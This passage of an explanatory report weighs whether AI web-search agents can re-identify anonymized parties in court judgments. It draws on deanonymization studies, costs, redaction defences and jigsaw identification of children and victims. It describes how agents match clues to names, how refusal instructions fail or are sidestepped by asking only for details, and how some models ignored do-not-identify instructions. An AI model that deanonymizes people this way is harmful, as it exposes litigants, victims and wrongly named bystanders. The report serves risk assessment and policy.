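|---|---|---|
| Older statistical matching | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Extract and search | 26.3% | 4.4% |
| Extract, search and reason | 54.2% | 45.1% |

Reasoning helps most when the attacker wants to be nearly certain. At 99% precision, it raised recall tenfold.

A longer list of candidates did surprisingly little to protect people. Recall at 90% precision fell from 68.3% with 1,000 candidates to 55.2% with 89,000. The researchers fitted the line

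recall (%) = 98.35 − 8.88 × log₁₀ N,

where N is the number of candidates. Making the list ten times as long therefore costs the attacker about nine percentage points. For a million candidates the line gives 45%, though nobody has tested the system on a list that long.

The number of matching facts made a much bigger difference. In another test, the researchers split the posts of 9,781 Reddit users who discussed films into two profiles per user, then tried to match the profiles using only the film reviews. At 90% precision, the system matched 3.1% of the users who had mentioned one film in both profiles and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more in both.

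### What happens when most targets have no match

In all of these matching tests, the right person was always on the list. Many litigants appear in no public source that tells their story, so a system that looks for them should find nothing. Lermen and colleagues studied this problem with 5,000 Reddit users who had a match on the list and 5,000 who did not. They calculated precision as

precision = π × TPR / (π × TPR + π × FMR + (1 − π) × FPIR).

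Here π is the share of targets who have a match, and TPR is recall. FMR is how often the system picks the wrong person for a target with a match, and FPIR is how often it picks anyone for a target without a match.

They report that the system would still reach 9% recall at 90% precision if only one target in 10,000 had a match. Their data can't support this. Among ten million targets, 1,000 would have a match, and the system would find 90 of them. To keep precision at 90%, it could give only about ten wrong names, or one per million targets. But even if the system made no errors on 5,000 users, its true error rate could be one in 1,700, which would produce about 6,000 wrong names alongside the 90 right ones.

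### Scientists who described their own papers

The interviews with scientists came from a set of 1,250 that Anthropic published in December 2025, in which an AI interviewer asked people how they used AI at work. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, had tried to re-identify the scientists before Lermen and colleagues did. In Li's study, a language model first picked out 24 of the 125 scientists who talked about work they had published. An agent then searched the web for publications that matched each description, rated each match, and gave reasons for and against it.

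The agent was very confident about seven interviews. Li checked them by hand and accepted six, which is a quarter of the 24 and about 5% of all the scientists. For the seventh, the paper had probably not been published yet, though the agent had found earlier work by mostly the same group. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than 50 cents.

Finding the publication doesn't always reveal who gave the interview, because a joint paper leaves several candidates. Some matches were theses, which have a single author. Nobody outside Anthropic has a list of the right answers, so Li and Lermen et al. each had to judge whether a match was convincing.

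Li told Anthropic about the problem a day after the release. Anthropic replied that the participants had agreed to the publication of their interviews, and called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". Litigants usually can't choose whether their cases are published, and they rely on redaction to protect their privacy.

### AgentDoxx: 822 interviews with known answers

For *AgentDoxx*, published in October 2026, Li and Jianing Wen ran an agent on all 1,250 Anthropic interviews. The agent gave a confident answer for 124, but in 60 of those cases it had found the published set of interviews instead of a person. The researchers ran the remaining cases up to four times and kept a name only if it came up at least three times. This left 43 people, or 3.4% of the total. Repetition is only weak evidence that a name is right, because an agent can make the same mistake in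 every run.

They therefore built a test with known answers. They chose 822 people who had taken questions from the public on Reddit and had linked to web pages about themselves. One language model collected facts from these pages, and another used some of the facts to write an invented interview with each person about AI at work. Models and human reviewers then looked for names and other direct identifiers to remove. About half of the collected facts appeared in the interviews in some form. Paid evaluators who had to tell the invented interviews from real ones were right 49.3% of the time, no better than guessing.

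The researchers tested 15 configurations, each a language model with particular settings. Those with web access could run up to ten searches per interview, and the researchers blocked results from the Reddit forum where they had found the people. The best five configurations correctly named between 47.0% and 48.3% of the people. Two of the five used open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

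The scoring was generous. An agent could list several names and get credit if one was right. To allow for spelling mistakes, the program that compared names also accepted any name with a Jaro–Winkler similarity of at least 0.80, so "Ingrid Holt" would count as correct for "Ingrid Vale", with a score of 0.89. The loose matching probably didn't inflate the results much, because an agent that names the wrong person will seldom pick someone with the same first name.

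### How much the searching added

Four of the models were tested with and without web access, and searching improved precision and recall for all four. Without searching, three of them could still name between 15% and 28% of the people, because they had learned about those people in training. The fourth, an older and smaller model, named 2.8%.

An agent can use web search to find a name or to check one it has already guessed. Kimi K3, one of the best five, found the name in its search results for 19.1% of the interviews. For another 22.4%, it searched for the right name before any result had contained it. Without web access, it still solved 81% of the interviews in which it had guessed the name first, but only 25% of those in which it had found the name in the results.

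This matters for litigants, because the Swiss tests suggest that models remember very few of them. Without help from memory, Kimi K3's success rate would probably be closer to 19% than to 48%, though searching alone might have turned up some of the names it had already guessed.

The agents struggled mainly to find the right page. When the target's name appeared anywhere in the search results, they gave the right answer 91.2% of the time. But even with the best configuration, the name appeared in the results for only 53.3% of the interviews. When an agent had the right name in its results but answered incorrectly, it usually named someone else.

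Longer searches didn't help much. The best five configurations took between 41 and 258 seconds per interview on average, with almost identical accuracy.

### Can the attacker trust the agent's confidence?

The agents also rated their confidence in each name. For the six strongest configurations with web access, between 18% and 45% of the proposed names were right. Among names rated "high" or "very high", between 89% and 97% were right. Part of this difference is unavoidable, since an agent that lists four names for one person must be wrong about at least three. Still, an attacker can get a much more accurate list by discarding the names rated lower.

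Models differ in how accurate they are at the same confidence rating. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 97% of the time when it rated its confidence "very high", but only 44% of the time when it rated it "high". DeepSeek-V4 Flash correctly identified 99% of the names it rated "very high" with web access, and 55% without it. An attacker who has no answers to check against can't tell how reliable a model's ratings are.

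Precision also depended on who the targets were. When the agents were confident about a name, they were right 90% of the time for professors and 48% of the time for actors. This counts against an argument by Lermen and colleagues. They accept that their recall may be higher than an attacker would achieve on real anonymous users, but they see no reason why a well-calibrated attacker would make more mistakes on those users. If the error rate can differ this much between two professions, it may also differ between forum users and litigants.

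### Masking names and asking the agent to stop

*AgentDoxx* also tested defences on 143 interviews that at least one of 12 attacker configurations had already solved, so the sample was easier than the full set. The table shows the average accuracy of the 12 configurations.

| Defence | Share of characters changed | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 75.1% |
| Mask names and similar entities | 0.42% | 62.0% |
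| Paraphrase passages that a trained model marks as identifying | 0.91% | 48.4% |
| Mask names and similar entities, then paraphrase | 1.50% | 45.9% |
| Delete the passages that the trained model marks | 2.64% | 35.1% |
| Replace true facts with false ones | 0.85% | 34.2% |
| Tell the agent not to identify anyone | 0% | 21.6% |

Masking names and similar entities is closest to what most courts do, and it was the weakest defence. At least one attacker still named the right person in 85.3% of the sample, because a job, a project and a period of time can identify someone without a name. The paper gives the same figure for Kimi K3 alone. If both figures are right, the other 11 attackers identified no one Kimi K3 had missed.

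Replacing facts with false details worked better, but some agents noticed the contradictions, attributed them to transcription errors and kept the correct name. A court couldn't use this method on facts that matter to the ruling. Deleting the marked passages raises a similar problem, so rewriting methods such as the one by Li and colleagues are designed to keep as much useful content as possible.

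The instruction not to identify anyone had the largest average effect, but the effect varied widely between models. Gemini 3.1 Pro and one version of GPT-5.6 Terra stopped naming the right people altogether. Llama 4 Maverick did not follow the instruction and named the right people slightly more often than it had without it.

The instruction also reduced naming more than searching. Average accuracy fell by 71%, while the share of runs in which the target's name appeared in the search results fell by only 43%, from 76.6% to 43.8%. Agents had already retrieved the name in 37% of the runs in which they gave none. Many agents that withheld the name also described the person in detail. One described a research fellow in biochemical engineering and named two institutions, which is enough for a reader to identify the person.

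An attacker who runs an open-weight model can leave the instruction out. Commercial chatbots sometimes refuse without being told to. The Decoder's *AI can link fake online names to real identities in minutes* describes a small trial in which chatbots were given data from an account on the gaming platform Steam. GPT-5 Pro and Claude both refused to look for the owner, while DeepSeek and Manus searched but found nothing useful.

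Refusals are also easy to get around, because the attacker doesn't have to ask for a name. *AgentDoxx* identified 43 people in the real interviews, and 27 of them also turned up when the models were asked only to extract details and find published work that matched those details.

### Why judgments might be easier

Above the Law's experiment on the unnamed US judge is still the only one of these tests to use an official legal document. It identified the judge correctly. In June 2026 the judge publicly acknowledged the conduct, and a letter from the chief judge of the regional appeals court confirmed the judge's identity, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Judge Ross Apologizes for ‘Harmful, Offensive’ Behavior* (2026).

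The clues in that case were of a kind common in judgments. Above the Law explains that the report revealed how long the judge's clerks served and that investigators had interviewed clerks going back to 2020, which ruled out any judge appointed later. The report also mentioned a hearing on the morning after an election party. Bloomberg Law's *Eleanor Ross Is US Judge Reprimanded for Sex in Chambers* describes how reporters found such a hearing in an archived copy of the judge's calendar, and court records showed that it had taken place.

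A judgment in a dismissal case gives the date of dismissal, the length of notice and the amount claimed, whereas an interviewee may say only that she changed jobs "a few years ago". A judge has usually checked the facts in the judgment, and an agent can use them both to find people and to rule them out. If a newspaper covered the trial, its report may share a dozen facts with the judgment, and the film experiment suggests that a dozen matches are far more useful than one.

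Related decisions provide more information, as they did when Deuber and colleagues checked their students' answers. An agent could compare several versions of a case much faster than a person could.

Agents can identify people from texts that contain no self-description, so litigants may be identifiable even though, unlike forum users, they don't write the texts about themselves. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (2026) tested an agent with web access on search histories that AOL had released in 2006 without users' names. The agent combined clues about a user's profession, region and affiliations, none of which was enough by itself, until they fitted only one person in public records.

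### Why they might be harder

The agents succeeded where a public page listed the target's name next to the facts in the text. Hacker News users had LinkedIn pages, and scientists had publications. *AgentDoxx* took the facts in its interviews from web pages about its subjects, so a matching source existed for everyone. A litigant may have no such source. Charpentier and Lison also found that re-identification depended on a matching source in their tests on Strasbourg judgments.

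Being well known isn't enough to make someone identifiable either. On average, the configurations confidently and correctly named 51% of the professors but only 6% of the actors. The researchers think this is because a professor's university, field and publications together fit only one person, whereas many actors share the same film credits.

By this logic, the vet who sued over her dismissal is fairly easy to identify, because her clinic probably had a staff page. A woman in a custody dispute is harder to identify. The judgment in her case may contain 50 precise facts about her marriage and her child, but an agent can't match them to anything if nobody has written about them elsewhere. The same applies to what an employer, a doctor or a former husband told the court about her.

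Much of the difference between the 48% in *AgentDoxx* and the 3.4% in the real interviews is probably due to how easy the test subjects were to find. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because the test on the real interviews used a single, weaker model and accepted only names that kept coming up. But most interviewees had no reason to advertise themselves online, and in that respect they are more like ordinary litigants than the 822 people from Reddit are.

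An agent also finds only what its search tool can reach. CanLII keeps its judgments out of search engines, so an agent that relies on ordinary web search will miss many related Canadian decisions unless the attacker connects it to a collection such as A2AJ's. Many newspaper archives are behind paywalls. Li expects future agents to have better access to paywalled material and internal databases, which would make parties easier to re-identify even if the judgments stayed the same.

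The risk therefore probably varies greatly from one litigant to another. The agents tested in 2026 may already be able to identify a litigant if a freely available newspaper article names her and describes the facts of her case. If the decision is the only public record of the dispute, a better agent would make little difference.

Researchers could test how web search affects re-identification using judgments from the European Court of Human Rights, which usually name the applicant. They would need to mask the names, block every copy of the original judgment from the search results, as *AgentDoxx* did with Reddit, and include cases that no newspaper covered.

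## Are children, victims and witnesses at greater risk?

Children, victims and witnesses are probably harder for a stranger to identify than most litigants, because there is less about them online. They are at greater risk from people who already know part of the story, such as classmates, relatives and abusers, and being identified often harms them more. Most of the evidence concerns identification by human readers. The tests of language models on Swiss and Strasbourg judgments did not report separate results for these groups, and nobody seems to have tested them specifically.

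### Jigsaw identification

Jigsaw identification is a form of linkage in which several reports, each harmless alone, together identify a person whom the law protects. No single source has to contain both the whole story and the name, and each publisher may be following the rules.

Take an invented nine-year-old, Lily Orme. Three texts about her family are online:

1. A family court judgment calls her "child A" and gives her age, her sex and the name of her village school. It adds that her father went to prison on 14 March 2024 for assaulting her.
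2. A local newspaper reports that Daniel Orme went to prison on 14 March 2024 for assaulting a child. It leaves out the child's name and the fact that he is her father.
3. The school's website congratulates Lily Orme on winning a swimming race.

Someone can use the date to link the judgment to the newspaper, then use the surname to link the newspaper to the school. Suppose the school has six other girls of Lily's age, and one person in 5,000 in the area has the surname Orme. The chance that one of the six shares the surname is about 6/5,000, or 0.12%.

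The judge needs to change both the date and the school. Suppose the judge only replaced the full date with "in 2024", and the newspaper reported 40 such sentences that year. A reader would then have 40 surnames to try at the school. If they are all as rare as Orme, the chance that any of the other six girls has one of them is only about 40 × 6/5,000, or 5%, so the daughter would probably still be the only match. If the judge only removed the school, a reader could still use the date to find the father's name, and anyone who knows him knows his daughter.

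### Nine young people and 21 judgments

Julia Brophy researches family justice in England. In 2015 she published a pilot study with Kate Perry and Eleanor Harrison in which young people tried to identify children from family judgments. The judgments came from BAILII, a free legal database. Since February 2014, official guidance had required certain judges to send BAILII their family judgments, usually in anonymized form.

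According to Family Law's *ALC and NYAS publish report on children's privacy* (2015), nine young people examined 21 judgments that the researchers had selected at random. They first looked for details that would let a classmate or neighbour recognize the child. Then they searched news sites and social media for matching stories. Where possible, they worked on judgments from areas they knew.

They concluded that 13 of the 21 judgments contained enough information for someone in the child's peer group or community to identify the child. Six judgments had at least four of the five kinds of detail they considered most dangerous: the area, the school, the children's sex and age, the extended family, and religious or cultural customs at home. They found news coverage online for 24% of the judgments and social media material for 33%.

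These figures are not success rates. The Transparency Project's *A blog post on important issues for children and open justice* points out that nothing in the study suggests the young people could name a child from a judgment alone, even with local knowledge. The study also doesn't state how many children they identified using the internet. Based on the details in the study, the post suggests there may have been only one, whose name appeared in several places on a grandparent's Facebook page. If so, the rate is 1 in 21, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.1% to 24%.

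The "dangerous" details also varied in how much they revealed. One judgment named the town where the family still lived, which was plainly a mistake. Another named two towns a family had moved to because of domestic abuse, though apparently neither was its current home.

The grandparent's page may have been legal, because the automatic ban on identifying a child in such proceedings ends when the proceedings do. However, a judge can attach conditions to the published judgment that protect the family for longer. The Transparency Project notes that relatives often have no legal advice and may feel that the court has wronged them.

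The participants had experience of care proceedings, yet most had little or no idea what the published judgments contained. The intimate detail shocked them.

Brophy and Marisol Smith later reported on judgments about child sexual abuse. They warned that even a judgment without a child's name or age can identify the child when combined with other sources, such as criminal proceedings against a relative. They wanted publication to stop for the time being, as the title of Local Government Lawyer's *Report urges halt to publication of judgments online* indicates.

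### What family judges now remove

In 2018 Andrew McFarlane, the senior family judge in England and Wales, endorsed two checklists by Brophy, which appear in the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Anonymisation and Avoidance of the Identification of Children* (2018). He replaced them with new guidance in *Transparency in the Family Courts* (McFarlane, 2024). The new guidance gives judges a starting point for each kind of detail, but they may depart from it.

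| Detail in a children's case | Starting point in 2024 | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| Names of the family | Replace, but never with real initials | They identify the child directly |
| Children's dates of birth | Remove, and perhaps give a year or an age bracket | They narrow the search, especially in small communities |
| Exact dates of incidents already in the news | Remove | Readers can match them with reports of a criminal trial |
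| Home and school addresses | Remove | They show where to look |
| Number of children, or that two are twins | Consider removing | Few families have six children or twins |
| Quoted messages and posts | Consider summarizing | A search may find the original |
| Local authority that brought the case | Usually name | It narrows the area, but the public should know who acted |

The two versions differ most on naming local authorities. Under the 2018 checklist, judges were to name the authority only if this carried no risk of identifying the children, or if the public interest outweighed the risk. The 2024 guidance favours keeping the authority's name and removing a less important detail about the family instead. For example, a judge might write "sibling" instead of "twin", or "a town in the South West" instead of "Truro".

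McFarlane also wants more judgments online. The guideline is five a year for a district judge, five to ten for a circuit judge and at least ten for a High Court judge. Counsel's *Litigating in an era of transparency* reports that judges fall far short of these targets, partly because anonymization takes so long. New Law Journal's *Chancellor sets out AI use on the Bench* describes a speech in which Colin Birss, the Chancellor of the High Court, explained that some judges now use an AI tool that suggests what to change when anonymizing a judgment.

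### An insider starts with the name

Under the 2024 guidance, judges should consider who they are trying to prevent from identifying the child. The guidance distinguishes the general risk of identification from the risk that classmates or neighbours will recognize the child, and from the risk that the child will find the judgment and recognize herself.

A stranger using a web-search agent starts with the judgment and needs a public source that leads to a name. Newspapers usually can't name victims, and a page about Lily's swimming race helps only if something else supplies her father's name.

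A classmate who wants to know what happened to Lily already has her in mind, so he only needs to check whether the story in the decision fits her. Replacing "Truro" with "a town in the South West" does little to stop him.

Suppose he thinks there is a 10% chance that a judgment is about Lily. It mentions that the family moved twice in one winter and that a grandmother took the children in. He knows that both facts are true of Lily, and perhaps one in 100 of the other families who might fit has the same history. The probability that the judgment is about her becomes

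0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01) ≈ 92%.

Neither fact would help a stranger much. The classmate already knew her name, but he can now read what her father did to her and what a psychologist thought of her mother.

The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary checklist warns that other pupils will remember an incident at school, and that some religious groups, though spread across the country, are so closely connected that members can easily recognize each other. Even invented initials need care, since a "Z" or a "Q" may suggest a particular ethnic or religious group.

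A language model could help an insider find the right judgment. The Transparency Project thought it extremely unlikely that ordinary young people knew about these judgments, or could navigate BAILII if they did. A chatbot connected to a collection of case law would let the classmate describe Lily's family in ordinary words and ask for similar cases. It could then compare his account with each judgment in detail.

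An instruction not to name people stopped some agents in *AgentDoxx*, but it would be less useful here because the classmate supplies the name himself. The model would have to detect that he is asking it to confirm a suspicion about a child. It could also confirm a suspicion that is wrong, and people at the school would then believe that another girl's history was Lily's.

### Why the Supreme Court of Canada let A.B. use her initials

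*A.B. v. Bragg* contains the clearest reasoning on how exposure affects a child. Someone had created a fake Facebook profile of a 15-year-old girl, using a variation of her name and attributing sexual preferences to her. She wanted the internet provider to identify the creator, and she asked to sue under her initials and to keep the profile's contents out of the press.

The girl argued that suing under her own name would defeat the purpose by exposing her to more ridicule from her peers, according to *A.B. v. Bragg Communications*, a summary by CIPPIC, a law clinic that intervened in the case. The Nova Scotia Court of Appeal ruled against her because it found she had not shown that she would suffer real and substantial harm.

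The Supreme Court of Canada unanimously disagreed in September 2012. It held that judges don't always need evidence of harm to the particular child, because they can infer some harms from the situation. Its argument went roughly as follows:

1. Children are vulnerable because of their age, whatever their individual temperament.
2. Publishing the name of a child who has suffered sexualized bullying is likely to victimize her again.
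3. A child who expects this will often not go to court, so in practice she loses the legal protection she was entitled to.
4. Hiding her name costs the press very little.

The judges, quoted in LawNow's *Children and Cyber Bullying*, wrote that without anonymity "the right to protection will disappear for most children". They compared the girl to complainants in sexual assault cases, whose anonymity they had already upheld as a justified limit on press freedom.

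The judges did allow the press to publish the parts of the fake profile that didn't identify her. Withholding the rest protects her from strangers, but anyone who had seen the profile on Facebook could recognize the published parts and learn that she was suing.

The third step depends on what victims expect, so better re-identification could do harm even if it rarely succeeds. A girl who believes that a chatbot can work out her name from a decision that calls her "A.B." may stay away from court.

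It is less certain how far the reasoning extends to adults. The law firm Fasken (2012) considered the opening for new privacy claims narrow, because the judges had stressed how vulnerable children are to cyberbullying. Adults have won similar protection elsewhere with other arguments. Law360's *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says* reports that a federal judge in California let a group of women sue xAI under pseudonyms over sexual deepfakes made with its chatbot Grok. The judge found their fear of threats and retaliation reasonable.

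### Complainants in sexual cases

A complainant in a sexual case may have little about her online, but the man she accuses may be widely named in the news. If he is her stepfather or her employer, his name and the relationship may be enough to find her. An agent would have to find him before it could find her, which is harder than finding one page with both names, though finding him may be easy.

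England guarantees sexual-offence victims lifelong anonymity. McFarlane tells judges to consider a complainant's views before publishing even an anonymized judgment, whether or not the court believed her. He also advises them to summarize graphic evidence. A further reason to do so, given in the 2018 guidance, is that paedophile networks may share explicit descriptions of abuse, a harm that can occur even if nobody identifies the child.

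A victim's abuser already knows who she is, but he may not know where she lives now. The Transparency Project lists violent people looking for families at confidential addresses among those with a motive to study judgments. Details such as a new town or a treatment centre may therefore endanger her, even though they matter little to someone who only wants her name.

### Refugees

The people a refugee fears may also know part of her story. Suppose the police in her country arrested 12 people at a protest, and three of them have since gone abroad. If the judgment in her case describes that protest, an official in that country can narrow her identity to at most three people before he looks anything up. He then learns from the judgment that she asked for asylum, what she said about the police, and perhaps who helped her leave.

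Judges have less freedom to make details vague in asylum cases. McFarlane suggests that a family judge could replace "Somalian" with "African", but a judge in an asylum case has to discuss conditions in a particular country. The date of a protest may also matter if the court has to decide whether an asylum seeker's account is believable.

Exposure can also affect relatives. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary checklist, written for family cases, warns that naming an ethnic group can have consequences "beyond border" because families have ties to communities abroad. Information about abuse can lead to rejection and damage a person's marriage prospects. It is hard to know how often hostile governments read asylum judgments, since they have no reason to disclose it.

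### Witnesses

A judgment may describe a witness in only a sentence or two, such as "a neighbour heard shouting". A stranger has almost nothing to search with, but everyone on the street may know which neighbour it was. The person she testified against usually knows who she is, so anonymity mainly protects her from his friends and family, and from curious people.

The 2024 guidance advises judges to hide the names of ordinary witnesses in divorce cases about money, but generally to name experts. Social workers and doctors fall in between, partly because their names can help identify the child. A social worker's name may narrow the search to one area team, and local people often know the community paediatrician.

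Witnesses may also have less say over anonymization. Judges should let all parties comment on it before publishing a decision, but a witness is not normally a party.

### Names that AI tools have already exposed

The known incidents involve names that were already online. In February 2025, the broadcaster RNZ reported that Google's AI summaries had revealed names that New Zealand courts had suppressed (Strang, 2025, *Google’s AI has been breaching NZ court name suppressions*). One was the name of a former president of the Act Party, which a simple search about a "prominent political figure" facing charges could reveal. He was the offender in a case about the sexual abuse of two teenage boys.

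Steven Price, a media-law expert, told RNZ that most suppression orders protect children or victims of sexual assault. He thought it very unlikely that Google's AI could get victims' names. That seems plausible for victims whom nobody has named online, but victims who have been named there cannot rely on it.

A much larger exposure followed the US Justice Department's release of its files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein in late 2025 and early 2026. Survivors allege in a class action that the documents "outed approximately 100" of them, as Tsui reported for CNN. They also sued Google, claiming that its AI Mode generates content that lets anyone contact the victims, according to Bloomberg Government's *Epstein Survivor Sues US, Google Over Release of Personal Data*. The department acknowledged improper disclosures and removed some documents, but copies remained elsewhere. It has since asked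 the court to dismiss the claims, arguing that the disclosure wasn't willful. Law360's *DOJ Says Revealing Epstein Survivor IDs Wasn't Intentional* reports that Google and xAI are also seeking dismissal.

These were failures to remove names, so no model had to work them out from clues. The Transparency Project mentions cases closer to jigsaw identification, in which journalists accidentally worked out who a child in a family judgment was and alerted the court, which someone who meant harm would not have done.

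## What would mass re-identification cost, and how many names would be wrong?

Running a web-search agent over 100,000 judgments would cost roughly $30,000 to $400,000 at 2026 prices. Paying law students for the same work would cost at least EUR 700,000. The number of wrong names would depend mainly on how many litigants are identifiable from public sources and how often the agent names someone when it should give up. Nobody has measured either for judgments.

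### Three things "at scale" can mean

People who warn about re-identification "at scale" may mean that anyone could now name a party they choose, that a program could pick out the easy cases in a large collection, or that it could name most of the parties there.

The European Commission drew similar distinctions in July 2026, when it told Google's parent company, Alphabet, how to anonymize search records before sharing them with rival search engines. The Commission considers the risk too high if an attacker could probably find a chosen person's searches, could probably find out who made a randomly chosen search, or could identify many people by fairly simple methods. Sánchez, Manzanares-Salor and Domingo-Ferrer (2026), who quote these criteria in *Anonymous in Name Only*, object that the Commission never puts a number on the acceptable risk.

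In *A Critical Appraisal and Motivated Intruder Test of A Search Dataset Anonymised*, d'Entremont, Pilgram and colleagues (2026) looked for the searches of 98,501 people, such as conference speakers and athletes, in data supplied by Alphabet. They correctly matched 0.094% of them, or about 93 people, and considered the risk insignificant. Sánchez and colleagues, who also worked with data from Alphabet, found people whom simple, repeatable methods could identify and concluded that the data was not anonymous. Both findings can be true, because some people can be very easy to identify even when the average risk is low.

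For court judgments, the evidence is strongest on identifying one chosen party. This takes only a few dollars or a weekend of free time if a public source includes the party's story and name.

Language models could plausibly pick out the parties who are easiest to identify, but this is untested. Agents have done it with interviews, naming about 3% to 4% of 1,250 real participants. Nothing suggests that anyone could name most parties. The best agents in *AgentDoxx* named fewer than half of their targets, even though every target had web pages about them.

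### An example with 100,000 judgments

The numbers in this example are made up to show the arithmetic. Suppose a collection holds 100,000 pseudonymized judgments with one hidden party each, and public sources make 5% of these parties identifiable. A system correctly names half of those 5,000 parties. In the other 95,000 judgments it should answer "I don't know", but it names somebody in 1% of them.

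It produces 2,500 correct names and 950 wrong ones, so its precision is 2,500 / 3,450, or about 72%. If the error rate is 0.1% instead, there are 95 wrong names, and precision rises to about 96%.

The general formula is

precision = p × r / (p × r + (1 − p) × f),

where p is the share of judgments whose party is identifiable, r is the share of those parties that the system finds, and f is how often it names someone in the remaining judgments.

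The formula simplifies the one by Lermen and colleagues and does not count wrong names in identifiable cases. Their agent named the wrong person for 25 of 338 Hacker News users, all of whom were identifiable. The same rate among the 5,000 identifiable litigants would add about 370 wrong names and lower precision from 72% to 65%.

### What if it isn't 5%?

The table keeps r at 50% and varies the share of identifiable parties.

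| Identifiable parties | Right names | Wrong names if f = 1% | Precision | Wrong names if f = 0.1% | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 50 | 999 | 5% | 100 | 33% |
| 1% | 500 | 990 | 34% | 99 | 83% |
| 5% | 2,500 | 950 | 72% | 95 | 96% |
| 20% | 10,000 | 800 | 93% | 80 | 99% |

The number of wrong names barely changes from row to row, because most judgments are unidentifiable in every row. Reaching 90% precision requires an error rate below about 0.3% if 5% of the parties are identifiable, and below about 0.06% if only 1% are.

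The available comparisons don't show which row is realistic. Li and colleagues ran an agent on the 1,250 interviews and kept the 53 (4.2%) for which it had found a specific person or a small group, such as a paper's co-authors. That figure counts only successes, so it corresponds to p × r. If the agent found only half of the identifiable people, p would be about 8%. The models that Nyffenegger and colleagues tested without web search named far fewer people, just one in 7,673 Swiss rulings (0.013%).

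The share must also depend on which judgments a court publishes. Deuber and colleagues cite an estimate that only 2.3% of German decisions from the past decade are on free official portals. If courts favor cases of public interest when they publish, the published decisions may be unusually easy to identify, and publishing more routine cases would lower the share.

The 1% error rate may be too low. In the *AgentDoxx* run on the real interviews, an agent confidently named someone in 72 cases. The researchers discarded 30 of these names because they did not come up consistently enough in repeated runs. Some of them may have been right, but if all 30 were wrong, the agent wrongly named someone in 2.4% of the interviews.

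### The bill

AI companies charge by the token. One of the five best configurations in *AgentDoxx*, GPT-5.6 Terra at its highest reasoning setting, read about 60,700 tokens per interview and wrote about 1,740. According to OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026), Terra has cost $2 per million tokens read and $12 per million written since 30 July. An attempt therefore costs

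60,700 × $2/1,000,000 + 1,740 × $12/1,000,000 ≈ $0.14.

Judgments are longer than these interviews, and the model rereads the text in each of about three rounds, so a judgment of 10,000 tokens would add about 5 cents. Fees for ten searches, at an assumed cent each, would bring the total to about 30 cents. *Sol now costs over 20% less*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, lists a discounted price of $0.20 per million tokens for text that the system has recently processed, which would cut the original 14 cents to about 10.

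| Who does the work | Cost per judgment | Cost for 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra, calculated as above | $0.30 | $30,000 |
| An agent that searched for interviewees' publications | Under $0.50 | Under $50,000 |
| An agent that identified forum users | $1 to $4 | $100,000 to $400,000 |
| One law student | EUR 7 | EUR 700,000 |
| Four law students working separately | EUR 28 | EUR 2.8 million |

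If we ignore the exchange rate, paying one student to work on each judgment costs between about 2 and 23 times as much as using an agent. The comparison is rough because the students also tried to recover streets, dates and companies, and the agents worked on other kinds of text.

The difference in time is larger. At 33 minutes per judgment, the students would need 55,000 hours for 100,000 judgments, or about 30 people working full time for a year. The agent that Li used took four minutes per interview, so 100 copies running at once could process 100,000 texts in under three days.

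An attacker who wants only the easy cases can spend much less by filtering first, as Li did with the scientists. In one *AgentDoxx* pipeline, only 199 of the 1,250 interviews reached the final search. Reading all 100,000 judgments once with Luna, OpenAI's cheapest GPT-5.6 model, would cost about $200.

If the filter keeps four-fifths of the identifiable judgments and a tenth of the others, 13,500 remain, and searching them costs about $4,000. With the other assumptions unchanged, the attacker gets 2,000 right names and 95 wrong ones, a precision of 95%. However, a filter that selects newsworthy cases also keeps the unidentifiable judgments that most resemble news stories about other people. If the error rate among the remaining unidentifiable judgments rises to 5%, the number of wrong names rises to 475 and precision falls to 81%.

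### Keeping only the confident answers

An attacker can also discard the names that the agent gives with lower confidence. If, in the original example, this keeps 70% of the right names and only 10% of the wrong ones, 1,750 right and 95 wrong names remain, and precision rises from 72% to 95%. Filtering also made the agents in *AgentDoxx* much more precise, but it kept between 17% and 92% of the right answers, depending on the configuration.

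Someone searching a whole collection can compare the proposed matches with one another, which is impossible with a single target. Lermen and colleagues ran a tournament in which a model repeatedly compared two proposed matches and chose the more plausible one. On Reddit histories they had split in two, this raised recall at 99% precision from 20% to 38%, but on film reviews it worked worse than ordinary confidence scores.

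An agent's confidence may be a much less reliable guide for judgments than for these texts, because in *AgentDoxx* there was always a right answer to find. Suppose an agent in such a test confidently names the right person in 35% of cases and the wrong one in 2%, which gives a precision of 95%. If it made confident mistakes at the same 2% rate across the 100,000 judgments, it would name 1,750 people correctly and 2,000 wrongly, and its precision would be 47%. The agent might give up more often when nothing matches, but only a test that includes unidentifiable judgments would show whether it does.

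Legal disputes also resemble one another. A news story about a different vet, dismissed by another clinic in the same spring, could match a judgment on occupation, sex, date and complaint. If the town doesn't fit, the agent may assume the court changed it, much as some agents in *AgentDoxx* explained away false details.

Human checking would remove some of the mistakes. Having a student spend half an hour on each of the 3,450 names in the original example would cost about EUR 24,000. But the student could check only against public sources. d'Entremont and colleagues had Google confirm their matches, and they spent three hours and EUR 105 on each correct match, not counting Google's time. They warn that unverified matches can make an attack look more successful than it is, and an attacker can't expect a court to confirm names.

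### When the name is wrong

Suppose an agent wrongly names Helen Marsh, a vet who left another clinic that year, as the claimant from Tarnbridge. A landlord who sees the result may turn her down because he thinks she sues people. She can't use the judgment to show the mistake because the court removed the claimant's name, and the court may refuse to disclose it. If she proves that she wasn't the claimant, she rules out one candidate and makes the real claimant slightly easier to find.

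Naming the wrong person does more harm if the judgment describes a crime. An agent may also find someone who was involved in the case but mistake her role, for example by naming a witness as the offender.

Agents can name only people they can find, so most of the people they wrongly name probably have detailed public profiles. The actual litigant may have no web page. *AgentDoxx* does not disclose its matches from the real interviews, partly because a mistake could implicate someone unrelated.

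### Who might run such a search?

There appears to be no public record of anyone re-identifying the parties across a whole collection of judgments. The likely users of such a method differ in how much they would care about mistakes.

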